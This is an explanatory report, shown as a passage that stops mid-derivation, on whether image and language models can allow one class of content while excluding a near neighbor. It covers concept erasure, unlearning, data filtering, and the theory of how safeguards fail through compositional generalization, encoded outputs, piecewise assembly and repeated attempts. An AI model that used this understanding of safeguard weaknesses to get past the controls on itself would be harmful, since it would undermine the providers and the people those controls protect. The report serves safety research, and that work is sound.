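# Can a generative model allow one kind of content and reliably exclude a closely related one?

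## What it means to allow one thing and exclude its neighbor

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data after training on a very large collection of examples. Developers often want a model to produce one kind of content but never a closely related kind, such as biology but not bioweapons, or adult sexual content but never sexual content involving minors. In this report, the permitted class is the content a developer wants, and the excluded class is the content the developer rules out. An excluded class is a near neighbor of a permitted class if it shares components, features or knowledge with it. Researchers have mostly used small, concrete cases to study whether anyone can build a model that produces a permitted class without its near neighbor, and how reliably.

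Any ordinary text-to-image model, which turns a written request (a prompt) into a picture, can draw a child or a glass of wine. Its provider may well want to keep both abilities but exclude pictures of a child drinking wine. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show why the obvious fixes fail. Removing "children" or "wine" from the model would ruin many harmless pictures. Blocking only the one phrase would still allow pictures of boys drinking beer, which have the same theme. The paper instead aims to change the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) so that pictures of underage drinking become much less likely, while the ability to draw everything else stays nearly the same.

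In the other case, the excluded content is a body of knowledge rather than a combination. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train language models that lack medicine but keep biology. Medicine was a harmless proxy for a dangerous subject, because they could not train models large enough to show measurable skill at the dangerous subject itself. They sorted abilities into a "forget" set, which was medicine, and a "retain" set, in which biology was the subject most at risk of being lost along with it. Medicine and biology share vocabulary and facts, so it is hard to decide where to separate them.

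### Three kinds of closeness

Some forbidden content, such as underage drinking, combines parts that are each allowed on their own. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, collected 51 such pairs, including a child and an arcade, which together suggest underage gambling, and a syringe and white powder, which suggest drug use. The gravest example is child sexual abuse material, which United States law defines as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, observe that this definition splits into two concepts that a model can learn separately. A developer could therefore delete every illegal image from the training data and still end up with a model able to combine the two. This ability to combine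 concepts never seen together in training is called compositional generalization, and it accounts for much of these models' usefulness.

In other cases the excluded class is a subset of the permitted one. The clearest example is separating 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. A face doesn't visibly change on an eighteenth birthday, and *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) cites earlier studies in which automatic age estimation becomes unreliable in the adolescent years where legal thresholds fall. A developer can only choose which errors to prefer. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) therefore scores child detectors on two rates, the share of child images they catch and the share of other images they wrongly flag. One rule in that benchmark flags a picture if the bottom of the estimated age range for any face is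 below 18, so a 22-year-old woman whose estimated range is 16 to 24 counts as a child. The person in a generated picture has no date of birth, so "17" can only mean that the prompt specified that age or that viewers would guess it.

Separating medicine from the rest of biology is like setting an age threshold, except that the line is even blurrier. Excluding a fictional character poses the same kind of problem. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses Spiderman as an example. Removing only the copyrighted images from a dataset removes too little, because photographs of people in Halloween costumes may remain. Removing comic books, spiders, the humanoid form and the colors red and blue would remove far too much. Any claim to have removed "Spiderman" depends on where the line is drawn between these extremes, and no procedure picks the right place.

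Sometimes, though, the permitted and excluded outputs are the same. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. Phishing emails, like many honest ones, warn of a deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never receives. Intimate imagery raises the same problem because the harm depends on whether the person shown consented. (Narayanan and Kapoor first listed such imagery as an exception to their argument, but changed their minds after a reader objected.) European law now makes consent the dividing line. A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026) covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (Radel-Cormann,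 *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026).

No training method can make a model distinguish between requests that differ only in whether the person pictured has consented. If two people send the same request, one with the subject's consent and one without, the model assigns the same probabilities to its possible outputs. Further training can change these probabilities, but they will still be the same for both people, so either both can get the picture or neither can. Adding "she has agreed" to the prompt does not help, since anyone can type it. Information about consent has to come from elsewhere, such as an identity check, a signed release or the history of an account.

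A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects that this argument is too sweeping, because some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and blanket statements don't help decide which. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model can properly exclude it, and the European ban likewise applies no consent test to such material. They also accept that a developer may refuse all nudity, which moves the line to something visible in the output but also blocks legitimate uses.

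The disagreement matters most in biology. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask about is ordinary synthetic biology, so guaranteeing that a model gives no help would require it to refuse all bioengineering requests. If they are right, part of the bioweapons problem is more like phishing than like age thresholds, and no division of the knowledge into allowed and excluded parts will fully solve it. Probably only some of the knowledge is specific enough to remove.

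### How the two kinds of model work

Most of the image research concerns diffusion models, particularly Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe its three parts. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers and can expand it back. A text encoder turns the prompt into another set of numbers, written *c*. A denoising network, guided by *c*, turns random noise into an array that the autoencoder can expand into a picture.

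To train the network, a developer takes a compressed picture, mixes in a random pattern of noise *n*, and feeds the network the noisy result *z*ₜ together with the encoded caption *c*. The subscript *t* indicates how much noise was added. The network, Φ, predicts the noise, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the average squared error, ‖*n* − Φ(*z*ₜ, *c*)‖². Generation starts from pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise and the program removes some of it, until a clean array remains, which the autoencoder expands into the picture. The early steps determine the main content of the picture, and the later ones fill in detail. Nie and colleagues therefore aim their edit at the early steps, where a child and a glass of wine first end up in the same scene.

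One refinement comes up often in later work. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt (∅), and the program combines them:

Φ(*z*ₜ, ∅) + α · [Φ(*z*ₜ, *c*) − Φ(*z*ₜ, ∅)]

In classifier-free guidance, the bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to the model's prediction. Setting α above 1 amplifies that difference, so the picture follows the prompt more closely. Because the term isolates the prompt's effect, a developer can also use it to steer the picture away from what a prompt describes.

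Developers usually train the denoising network from scratch and reuse an existing text encoder and autoencoder, as Creţu and colleagues note. The network could therefore train on pictures with no children in them and still receive its prompts through a text encoder that learned the word "child" from somebody else's data.

A language model is trained to predict each token in a text, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Training penalizes the network by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This first stage, called pretraining, uses an enormous amount of text. Nobody chooses which subjects the network learns or in what proportions, and it tends to pick up whatever helps it predict the text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from the scraps of French quoted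 in them. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller set of examples to follow instructions and decline some requests. Rathi and Radford doubt that fine-tuning can remove abilities, because they think it mostly draws out those the model gained in pretraining.

### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can act on the training data, on the training process, on the finished parameters, or on the system around the model.

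Data filtering means removing examples of a concept or subject before training starts. Its great advantage is that developers can search a dataset, whereas Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can look up a fact in a model's parameters and delete it like a database entry. But filtering doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce what was removed. In their example, a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may produce a particular one even if the developer removed every record of it.

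A developer can leave unwanted text in the training data but limit what the network learns from it. In one version that Rathi and Radford tested, the medical tokens remain as context for the words that follow, but the network isn't trained to predict the medical tokens themselves.

Unlearning is the general term for removing knowledge or abilities from a model after training. In image models it takes the form of concept erasure, which edits the model, or steers it as it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Post-hoc suppression covers any removal after the main training. Most of these methods attempt less than their names suggest. *Position* (2026) argues against the loose use of "unlearning" for language models and reserves the word for methods that aim to match a model retrained without the data in question. Many so-called unlearning methods instead make certain outputs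 less likely, overwrite answers or train the model to refuse. A model altered in these ways may stop giving the expected answer but still express the same knowledge in paraphrase.

System-level safeguards do not change the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the model from the service people use, which may check the prompt before generation, the image afterward, or both. Such a check has to recognize what it blocks, so, as Bogen and colleagues point out, a service whose model has not learned Spiderman still needs a filter that has learned to recognize him.

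How useful each of these is depends on who holds the model's parameters, also called weights. With a closed-weight model, people send requests to the provider's service and get back only the output. The provider can filter, keep records and close accounts, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that reviewing an account after hundreds of requests is far easier than judging each request as it arrives. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and change. Its users can run it without a filter, so the only safeguards left are those the developer built in through the data, the training or the parameters. Users can also fine-tune the model to restore what the developer removed, and tamper resistance measures how much further training that takes. Some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, so the two categories overlap slightly.

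### What "reliably" means

The European ban asks for safeguards that "reliably prevent" the prohibited images, and Radel-Cormann's account of it gives no figure. Creţu and colleagues offer a way to supply one. Let *r* be the probability that a single attempt yields the excluded content. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a safeguard works 99% of the time, *r* is 1%, and someone who keeps trying has a 95% chance of succeeding within 299 attempts. At ten seconds a picture, that takes about fifty minutes. If *r* is 0.1%, reaching the same chance takes 2,995 attempts, or a little over eight hours, which a computer can easily do overnight. The number of attempts needed is roughly 3 divided by *r*, so making the safeguard ten times better only multiplies the attempts by ten.

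Attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. A filter that has blocked a prompt once will usually block it again, so repeating the prompt succeeds less often than the formula predicts. But a person who studies the failures and rewords the request raises *r*. The value of *r* therefore depends on both the model and the method of attack, and a low value measured with low-effort prompts is weak evidence of reliable exclusion.

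Creţu and colleagues turn this into a standard of security based on time. The time needed to modify the model plus the time needed for all the attempts should exceed some long period, and they suggest 20 years as an example. For a closed model that nobody can modify, with one machine making a picture every ten seconds, *r* would have to be below roughly one in 21 million. For an open model, they would want modification to take about as much effort as training from scratch, but existing methods take less than an hour.

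The same arithmetic limits what a test can establish. If an evaluator makes 1,000 attempts and all of them fail, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that *r* is below about 0.3%. Showing that *r* is below one in 21 million would take about 63 million failures in a row. Nobody can try every possible prompt, and Creţu and colleagues add that current theory is too weak to prove security instead. So "reliably" has to mean reliably against a stated amount of effort.

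Whatever method is used, the model must rarely produce the excluded content, even when someone tries to elicit it, and must still produce the permitted content well. A model that outputs only gray squares never draws underage drinking, but it fails the second requirement. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, similarly describe the aim of concept erasure as blocking the target while preserving good pictures of other concepts. Creţu and colleagues discuss an earlier image model whose developers removed all pictures of people from its training data and then could not prompt it to produce any image of a person, harmful or otherwise. That model meets the first requirement very well, but it is less general than any image model on the market.

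Incompetence can be mistaken for safety in less obvious ways. Zhang and colleagues found that some weaker image models looked safe on forbidden pairs because they failed to draw both items, so the researchers count a case only when both items appear. The permitted content worth checking is the content closest to what is excluded. A language model with its medical knowledge removed will very likely still write good English, which reveals little about how precisely that knowledge was removed, so Rathi and Radford measured biology separately. They compared methods at equal damage to medicine to see which did less harm to biology.

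## Theory and toy models: how a model makes combinations it never saw

Basic probability explains why a model can draw a child drinking wine even if its training data contained no such picture, and why it sometimes can't.

### Adding two directions

Let *x* be a picture, *a* the statement that it contains a child, and *b* the statement that it contains wine. The finished picture settles both statements, so once you have it, learning that *a* is true tells you nothing more about *b*. In other words, *a* and *b* are conditionally independent given *x*, and p(*a*, *b* | *x*) = p(*a* | *x*) · p(*b* | *x*). Bayes' rule then gives

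p(*x* | *a*, *b*) ∝ p(*x*) · p(*a* | *x*) · p(*b* | *x*) ∝ p(*x* | *a*) · p(*x* | *b*) / p(*x*)

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". A denoising network's prediction is, up to scale and sign, the direction in which the logarithm of this probability rises fastest. Logarithms turn products into sums, so

Φ(*z*ₜ, *a* and *b*) = Φ(*z*ₜ, *a*) + Φ(*z*ₜ, *b*) − Φ(*z*ₜ, ∅)

The direction for the pair is the direction for "child" plus the direction for "wine" minus the unconditional direction. Computing this doesn't require a picture of a child with wine. *Diffusion Models with Double Guidance* (2025) credits the rule to a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues.

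Taken literally, though, the formula can't produce anything new. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* that the product is zero wherever either factor is zero. If no training picture of a child contained wine, then p(*x* | child) is zero for every picture with both, and so is the product. A network that had learned its training data exactly would never draw a child with wine.

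Bradley and colleagues explain that composition often works anyway because each concept's direction may change only its own part of the picture. Suppose one model draws an object in the lower left of an empty scene and another draws one in the upper right. If the program starts from the direction for an empty scene and adds what each object changes, each object appears in its own corner, because the two changes affect different pixels. In experiments with up to nine objects, this worked for several objects and then degraded. When the researchers used the average training picture as the baseline, as the formula above does, composition failed completely, and asking for many objects often produced none. Similar reasoning can cover style and content, which overlap in pixels but may separate in more abstract features. The researchers studied programs that add separate predictions, so their results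 may not apply when a user types "a child with wine" and one network receives the whole phrase, since that network need not compute the sum.

The independence assumption can also fail, because it holds for a finished picture but usually not for the noisy ones the network works on. In heavy noise, a blur might be a wine glass or a cup of juice, and knowing that there is a child in the scene changes the odds. *CFGComposer* (2026), a paper on generating motion from audio and text, derives the exact rule, which is the sum above plus an interaction term. This term depends on both conditions together and is zero only if they are independent at that level of noise.

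Correlations in the training data do more damage. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) proves that standard training reproduces each concept along with whatever usually accompanies it in the training set. A model that has only seen children with milk learns "child, probably with milk". *CoInD* (2025) examines the smallest case, where two attributes have two values each and one of the four combinations is missing from the training data. A standard diffusion model interpolates between the combinations it has seen and gets the missing one wrong. Training the network to respect conditional independence fixes this. The direction for the missing combination, (+, +), is then the direction for (+, −) plus that for (−, +) minus that for (−, −), and the model has seen all three of these combinations.

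So deleting the pair from the training data has some effect, because it makes the two parts negatively correlated. But the resulting failure to combine them also hinders people who want unusual but harmless pictures, and researchers are trying to fix it. A developer who relies on this failure to exclude content could lose that protection as image generation improves.

### Experiments with shapes and colors

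To find out when networks combine concepts, researchers train small models on data they generated themselves, so they know exactly which combinations the model has seen. An early example, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), used pictures of a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small. The model trained on four of the eight possible classes: large red circles and the three classes that differ from them in one attribute. It received a short code for each class instead of a written caption.

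The model learned the training classes first. By about the 20th pass through the data, it could also draw unseen classes that differed from a training class in one attribute. The small blue triangle, which differed from every training class in at least two attributes, appeared suddenly at around the 40th pass. The model had learned shape and size well before then, and the delay came from learning to change color. A similar experiment on photographs of faces, with gender, smiling and hair color as the attributes, partly reproduced this order.

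Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a toy formula. If a model has probability *p* of acquiring each basic ability at each step, and never loses one, then the probability that it has all *n* abilities after *t* steps is

[1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ]ⁿ

With *p* at 5%, the probability of having a single ability after 20 steps is 64%, but the probability of having three together is only 26%. After 60 steps, the probabilities are 95% and 87%. The combination lags far behind its parts at first, then catches up quickly. Some of this pattern comes from the scoring, because the researchers multiplied the probabilities that each picture's shape, color and size were right. That is reasonable for a task in which everything has to be right at once, but it means the experiment is not independent evidence for a product rule.

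In the same study, composition failed when the only small shape in the training data was a triangle. The model drew small triangles even when the researchers asked for small circles. Fine-tuning on more classes either failed to fix the error or overwrote other things the model had learned. The argument about correlations predicts this error, since nothing in training required the model to separate "small" from "triangle".

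Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, tested how much variety a model needs before it separates shape from color. They used four shapes and eight colors, which make 32 possible combinations, and separately varied the share of combinations in the training data and the number of images of each. For a fixed total of 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images, including more combinations raised accuracy on the unseen ones, while adding images of the same combinations gave no consistent gain. With three quarters of the combinations and 10,000 images, the model got every unseen combination right. In further runs with other numbers of shapes and colors, accuracy on unseen pairs was near 40% when each shape appeared in two colors on average, between 59% and 100% with four colors, and 100% with six or more.

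These numbers suggest that deleting a pair is not enough to exclude it. Removing one combination out of 32 leaves 97% of them, and the shape still appears in seven other colors, so by this measure the model should easily draw the deleted pair. To prevent that, the developer would also have to delete many permitted combinations, until the shape appeared in only two or three colors.

Not every pair of skills behaves this well. Shape and count never combined properly. Even with three quarters of the combinations in training, only 10% of pictures had the right shape and 46% the right number of objects, and in most samples the objects touched and merged. The researchers also asked for values outside the training range, to see whether failure in one skill spreads to the others. Mostly it didn't, so treating skills as independent is a decent first approximation, but it can be badly wrong. Position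 was an exception. In a model with four skills, asking for a position outside the training range reduced accuracy on shape from 100% to 32%, while accuracy on color stayed at 100%.

In these experiments the user names the combination with labels the model already knows. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its method starts from one example image of an unseen combination, searches a trained model for related patterns the model has learned, and multiplies them together, much as in the formula above. It was tested on colored digits, with 40 of 160 combinations of digit, digit color and background held out, and on faces, with 23 of 74 combinations of attributes held out. The scores measured how realistic the samples were and how much of the class's variety they covered. On digits the method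 scored 63%, or 76% after fine-tuning, while using the nearest classes from training scored below 7%. On faces it scored 16%, or 25% after fine-tuning, while sampling around the example image scored 20%. The method can thus recover the parts of an unseen combination from a model that has no label for it, but so far it works well only on very simple pictures. It also requires access to the model's internal predictions and an example of the combination.

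### Cutting one part

Suppose a model draws a recognizable child in 90% of attempts and a recognizable glass of wine in 90%. If the two succeed or fail independently, the model draws both in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of attempts. If a developer cuts the success rate for wine to 10%, the model draws both in only 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%.

This is a bad trade-off. A user who wants a picture of a dinner table now gets the wine only one time in ten, yet anyone trying for the forbidden pair still has a 95% chance of getting it within 32 attempts. To meet the previous section's standard of one success in 21 million this way, the developer would have to cut the rate of wine to about one in 19 million, which amounts to removing it altogether.

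A better method has to act on the pair. If the pair's success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × *m*, then *m* equals 1 when the parts are independent, and the developer wants to push *m* close to zero while keeping both 0.9s unchanged. This is mathematically possible because the network receives the whole prompt, so it can in principle learn an exception for one combination. Such an exception would appear in the interaction term of the exact composition rule. The toy experiments suggest that *m* tends to be close to 1 unless someone intervenes, at least when the training data are varied. The exception also needs the right scope, covering a boy with a beer but not a boy next to his mother's beer. Whether edits to large image models achieve this is an empirical question, addressed in the tests on combinations.

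### Formal limits on removal

Several papers go further and argue that removal must fail, or must do damage, whatever method the developer uses. Their assumptions differ a lot.

Unlearning, strictly defined, means matching a model retrained without certain data. *Position* notes that the unlearned model must then also lose any useful ability it owed to those data. This limit follows from the definition and does not determine whether a developer can build the model they want.

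Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfectly removing knowledge from a model can be insufficient. In their example, a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer removes every trace of tigers, the model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for other animals. A user can then describe a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" would prevent this but would damage the model's concept of a zebra. They conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) similarly says that unlearning is inherently limited because models can combine harmless knowledge into new abilities.

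The argument is informal and assumes that the model can learn from its prompt, that it still has the component knowledge, and that the user can supply whatever is missing. Any good language model meets the first condition. Whether the third holds depends heavily on the subject. A user can describe a tiger in one line, but some subjects consist of thousands of experimental results that nobody could derive from a textbook, and a user who had to supply all of those would already have most of what they wanted. So the argument is convincing for combinations and short definitions, but much weaker for large bodies of specialized fact. This report later covers experiments that put removed facts back into a language model's prompt.

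Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, prove that under certain conditions a filter that classifies a model's outputs by meaning must either allow everything or block everything. If it allows some texts and forbids others, there is a code that turns forbidden texts into allowed ones, and if the user has the code and the filter does not, any allowed text might be an encoded forbidden one. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user asks for, and that the filter treats a text as forbidden whenever the user might be able to decode it into something forbidden. The result depends mainly on the second assumption. A provider that accepts some risk that an innocent-looking recipe is a coded message, as providers do, can run a useful filter.

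Their other argument, which doesn't depend on codes, is that a user can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. No filter that checks one conversation at a time can catch this, but the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. The authors grant that this is sometimes demanding and that the risk has to be judged case by case. Both arguments are about filters and don't address a model that lacks the forbidden ability in the first place. A model can't encode knowledge that it doesn't have and can't derive, so if anything these arguments are a reason to try removing the ability.

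*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves that preventing this kind of assembly can limit how much a model helps honest users. The paper measures leakage as the amount by which the model's answers increase a user's confidence in a forbidden conclusion, and it requires a provider to keep expected leakage below a limit ε for the worst-case user. An honest user's benefit from an answer then can't exceed the sum of a measure of how far their question differs from the forbidden one, the amount the answer teaches about permitted conclusions, and ε. This sum is large when the honest question is far from anything forbidden, so the limit hardly matters, but a user whose honest question nearly coincides with a forbidden one can benefit little.

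This result fits the biology example well because the trade-off arises exactly where the permitted and excluded classes meet. The result does not show that exclusion is impossible, and the severity of the trade-off depends on ε. In the simplest case, leakage also adds up across questions, so a provider who wants to keep the total over 100 questions below some level must limit each answer to a hundredth of that level. One mechanism in the paper limits leakage by withholding answers at random, and every honest user subject to it loses the same proportion of the model's usefulness.

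The most direct theorem about separating related abilities is in Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*. It concerns erasing one concept from an image model, say horses, while keeping donkeys. When a network processes a prompt it produces internal numbers called activations, and the activations for all horse prompts fill some region of a high-dimensional space. The theorem states that

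γ ≥ κ (1 − ε) / *L*

Here κ is the share of the horse region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts, and ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces a horse. *L* is the most that the chance of drawing something can change when activations move by one unit, and γ is the average distance that the edit moves the activations of other concepts. The authors estimate κ at 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles, and *L* at about 0.17. Erasing horses until at most 5% of attempts to produce one succeed would then move the activations of other concepts by at least 4.4 units on average. Erasing castles to the same level would move them by at least 1.5 units.

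If the assumptions hold and the concepts overlap, no edit can erase one concept perfectly (ε = 0) and leave everything else untouched (γ = 0). That rules out very little, because no developer needs either value to be exactly zero. Two of the assumptions are also questionable. The proof requires the share of prompts about other concepts that fall in the overlap to be at least κ, but κ is a share of the horse region, not of everything else. Donkey prompts may well fall in the overlap, but prompts about castles and cars won't, so the requirement becomes less plausible as the average includes more unrelated concepts. The proof also requires the edit to push a nearby donkey prompt about as far as a horse prompt, which a sufficiently precise edit might avoid.

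More importantly, γ measures how far activations move inside the network, not how much the pictures degrade. *L* limits how much the output can change for a given movement, but there is no minimum change, so the donkey activations could move by 4.4 units and the model could still draw a good donkey.

The evidence that donkeys get worse is therefore experimental. None of the 13 methods that Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested scored both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on preserving neighbors. The method with the most thorough erasure kept 32% of the model's performance on the neighbors of "castle", where the measured overlap was lowest, and only 2% on the neighbors of "dog", where it was highest. One would expect this pattern from the theorem, though the proof doesn't establish it. The overlap depends on when it is measured. For castles, κ is 0.27 halfway through generation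 but 0.77 at an earlier step. The experiments covered only objects, and Wang and colleagues list harmful content among the things they did not test.

How much two concepts overlap in a model also depends on how the developer trained it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models whose training had left their knowledge more or less entangled. With two of the three unlearning methods, when the models had forgotten the same amount, the least entangled models lost about a quarter as much of what they were supposed to keep as the most entangled one. With the third method, the advantage was only 1.3-fold. The changes in training may also have altered other properties of the models, so entanglement might not be the whole cause. If the result holds up, developers could train a model so that later removal does less harm.

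These results show that an ability is harder to remove the more it shares with the ability to be kept, and that guarantees against every possible user are hard to achieve. None of them shows that a developer cannot build a model that has one ability and lacks a closely related one.

### From toy models to large ones

Okawa and colleagues compare their small models to laboratory mice and warn against applying the findings directly to large generative models. A toy model receives a clean code for each attribute, while a text-to-image model receives a sentence processed by a text encoder, whose training data may have included the deleted pair. Researchers can also list every attribute in a toy dataset and check for a red triangle with a few lines of code, but nobody has a complete list of what a child can do in a picture or a simple rule for recognizing underage drinking.

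It is unclear whether the toy results understate or overstate how well large models combine concepts. Large training sets show children with thousands of different objects, far more than the six colors per shape that were enough in Sethi and colleagues' toy experiments, so large models might combine concepts more readily. But when the same researchers tested eight existing text-to-image models on basic skills, none drew objects at the requested size, and the best got the number of objects right only 58% of the time.

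The gap matters most for data filtering. Okawa and colleagues also varied how many examples of a class the training data contained. The model needed only about ten images to learn to change color. It needed more to learn to change shape, and didn't learn it below a clear threshold. They suggest that a filter might not have to be perfect, as long as it leaves fewer examples than the threshold. But their training set had about 5,000 images, so ten images is 0.2% of it. If the share matters, the threshold in a set of a billion images would be two million, and even a mediocre filter could get below that for a rare subject. If the absolute number matters, the filter would have to miss fewer than about ten images.

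## Concept erasure: how it edits a trained image model

Concept erasure edits a finished model, often within minutes, instead of retraining it from scratch on filtered data. Such retraining took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time for Stable Diffusion 2.0, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023).

To take a harmless example, a developer might want a model that never imitates Van Gogh but can still paint harbors and imitate Monet.

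### Training the model away from a concept

The method in that paper, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs no pictures, only the words "Van Gogh". The developer makes two copies of the denoising network. One copy, Φ₀, stays frozen, and training changes the other, Φ, until its prediction for "Van Gogh" matches this target:

Φ(*z*ₜ, *c*) ← Φ₀(*z*ₜ, ∅) − η · [Φ₀(*z*ₜ, *c*) − Φ₀(*z*ₜ, ∅)]

Here *z*ₜ is a partly denoised image, *c* is the encoded phrase "Van Gogh", ∅ is the empty prompt, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The bracketed term is how much the name changes the model's prediction. ESD subtracts this term, whereas classifier-free guidance adds it.

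At each training step, Φ partly generates a picture for "Van Gogh". Φ₀ then predicts the noise in it, once with the name and once with an empty prompt. The program combines these two predictions as above and adjusts Φ to reduce the squared error between Φ's prediction and the combined one. The researchers ran 1,000 such steps.

The formula comes from a target distribution, p(*x*) ∝ p₀(*x*) / p₀(*c* | *x*)^η, where p₀ is the original model's distribution over pictures *x* and *c* is the concept to erase. Suppose the original model would label one picture "Van Gogh" with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.009. With η = 1, the first picture's probability relative to the second falls by a factor of 100. Bayes' rule and logarithms turn this distribution into the training target, as they did for the rule for adding "child" and "wine", except that here the concept's term is subtracted.

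If training leaves the empty-prompt prediction roughly unchanged, the edited model responds to Van Gogh's name by steering the picture away from his style, rather than ignoring the name. Guidance of strength α used to push the picture toward the style by α times the bracketed difference, and now pushes it away by ηα times that difference. The formula doesn't specify where the picture should end up. *All but One* (2023) criticizes ESD for this, because it tends to turn the erased concept into something unrelated.

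The developer must also choose which parameters to train. The text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding *e*. In the network's cross-attention layers, a matrix *W*ₖ turns the embedding into a key and a matrix *W*ᵥ turns it into a value. Each region of the unfinished picture supplies a query. The better a query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the layer adds to that region. The words of the prompt therefore influence the picture through the cross-attention layers. Other layers add car-like features to a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car".

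ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and has little effect on other artists. ESD-u trains the remaining layers and also removes aspects of his style from many other artists' pictures. Neither version changes the text encoder, so "Van Gogh" still produces the same embedding. ESD-x also keeps the old parameters of the layers that produce swirls and thick brushwork, but changes how the name connects to those layers.

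ESD-x erased styles well in its developers' test, which covered five modern artists and art series. Thirteen people rated, on a five-point scale, how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five real works. Genuine works averaged 3.85, the original model's imitations 3.21, and imitations made after erasure 1.12.

Objects were harder to erase. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues used ESD-u to erase ten kinds of object, each in a separate model. On average, a classifier recognized the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%, but recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. After "church" was erased, the pictures no longer had crosses, but the classifier still recognized a church in 54.2% of them. Raising η removes more of the unwanted concept but does more damage to other pictures. For nudity, η = 1 removed 83% of cases and cut the accuracy of ordinary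 object pictures by 7%, while η = 10 removed 92% and cut accuracy by 34%.

### Mapping the concept onto a substitute

If the model must not draw Van Gogh's style, what should it draw when someone requests it? Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, leave the answer to the developer, who names an "anchor" concept that is broader than the target or similar to it. Their examples replace Van Gogh with "painting" and Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, with "cat". Training then reduces

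‖Φ(*z*ₜ, *a*) − Φ(*z*ₜ, *c*)‖

where *c* is a prompt with the target in it and *a* is the same prompt with the anchor instead. Each training step holds the first prediction fixed, so only the prediction for Grumpy Cat moves toward the prediction for a cat.

To make the training set, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures from 200 prompts about cats, then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. They also kept training the model on ordinary cats, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the edit could otherwise spread to them. A cruder approach, training the model to do badly on the target, damaged related concepts more. Concept ablation takes about five minutes per concept. However, *All but One* notes that the effect of anchors leaks to nearby concepts.

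### Solving for the new parameters directly

Since *W*ₖ and *W*ᵥ are ordinary matrices, a developer can calculate new ones without any training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do this with a method called UCE. The developer writes two lists, *E* for embeddings to change and *P* for embeddings to preserve, and finds the matrix *W* that minimizes

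Σ ‖*W* *e*ᵢ − *W*₀ *g*ᵢ‖² + Σ ‖*W* *p*ⱼ − *W*₀ *p*ⱼ‖²

*W*₀ is the original matrix. The first sum runs over list *E*, and *g*ᵢ is the embedding of the substitute for *e*ᵢ. It is the "change" term, which is small when the new matrix treats "Van Gogh" as the old one treated, say, "art". The second sum, over the embeddings *p*ⱼ in list *P*, is the "preserve" term, which is small when the new matrix treats "Monet" as the old one did. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution:

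*W* = *W*₀ (Σ *g*ᵢ *e*ᵢᵀ + Σ *p*ⱼ *p*ⱼᵀ) (Σ *e*ᵢ *e*ᵢᵀ + Σ *p*ⱼ *p*ⱼᵀ)⁻¹

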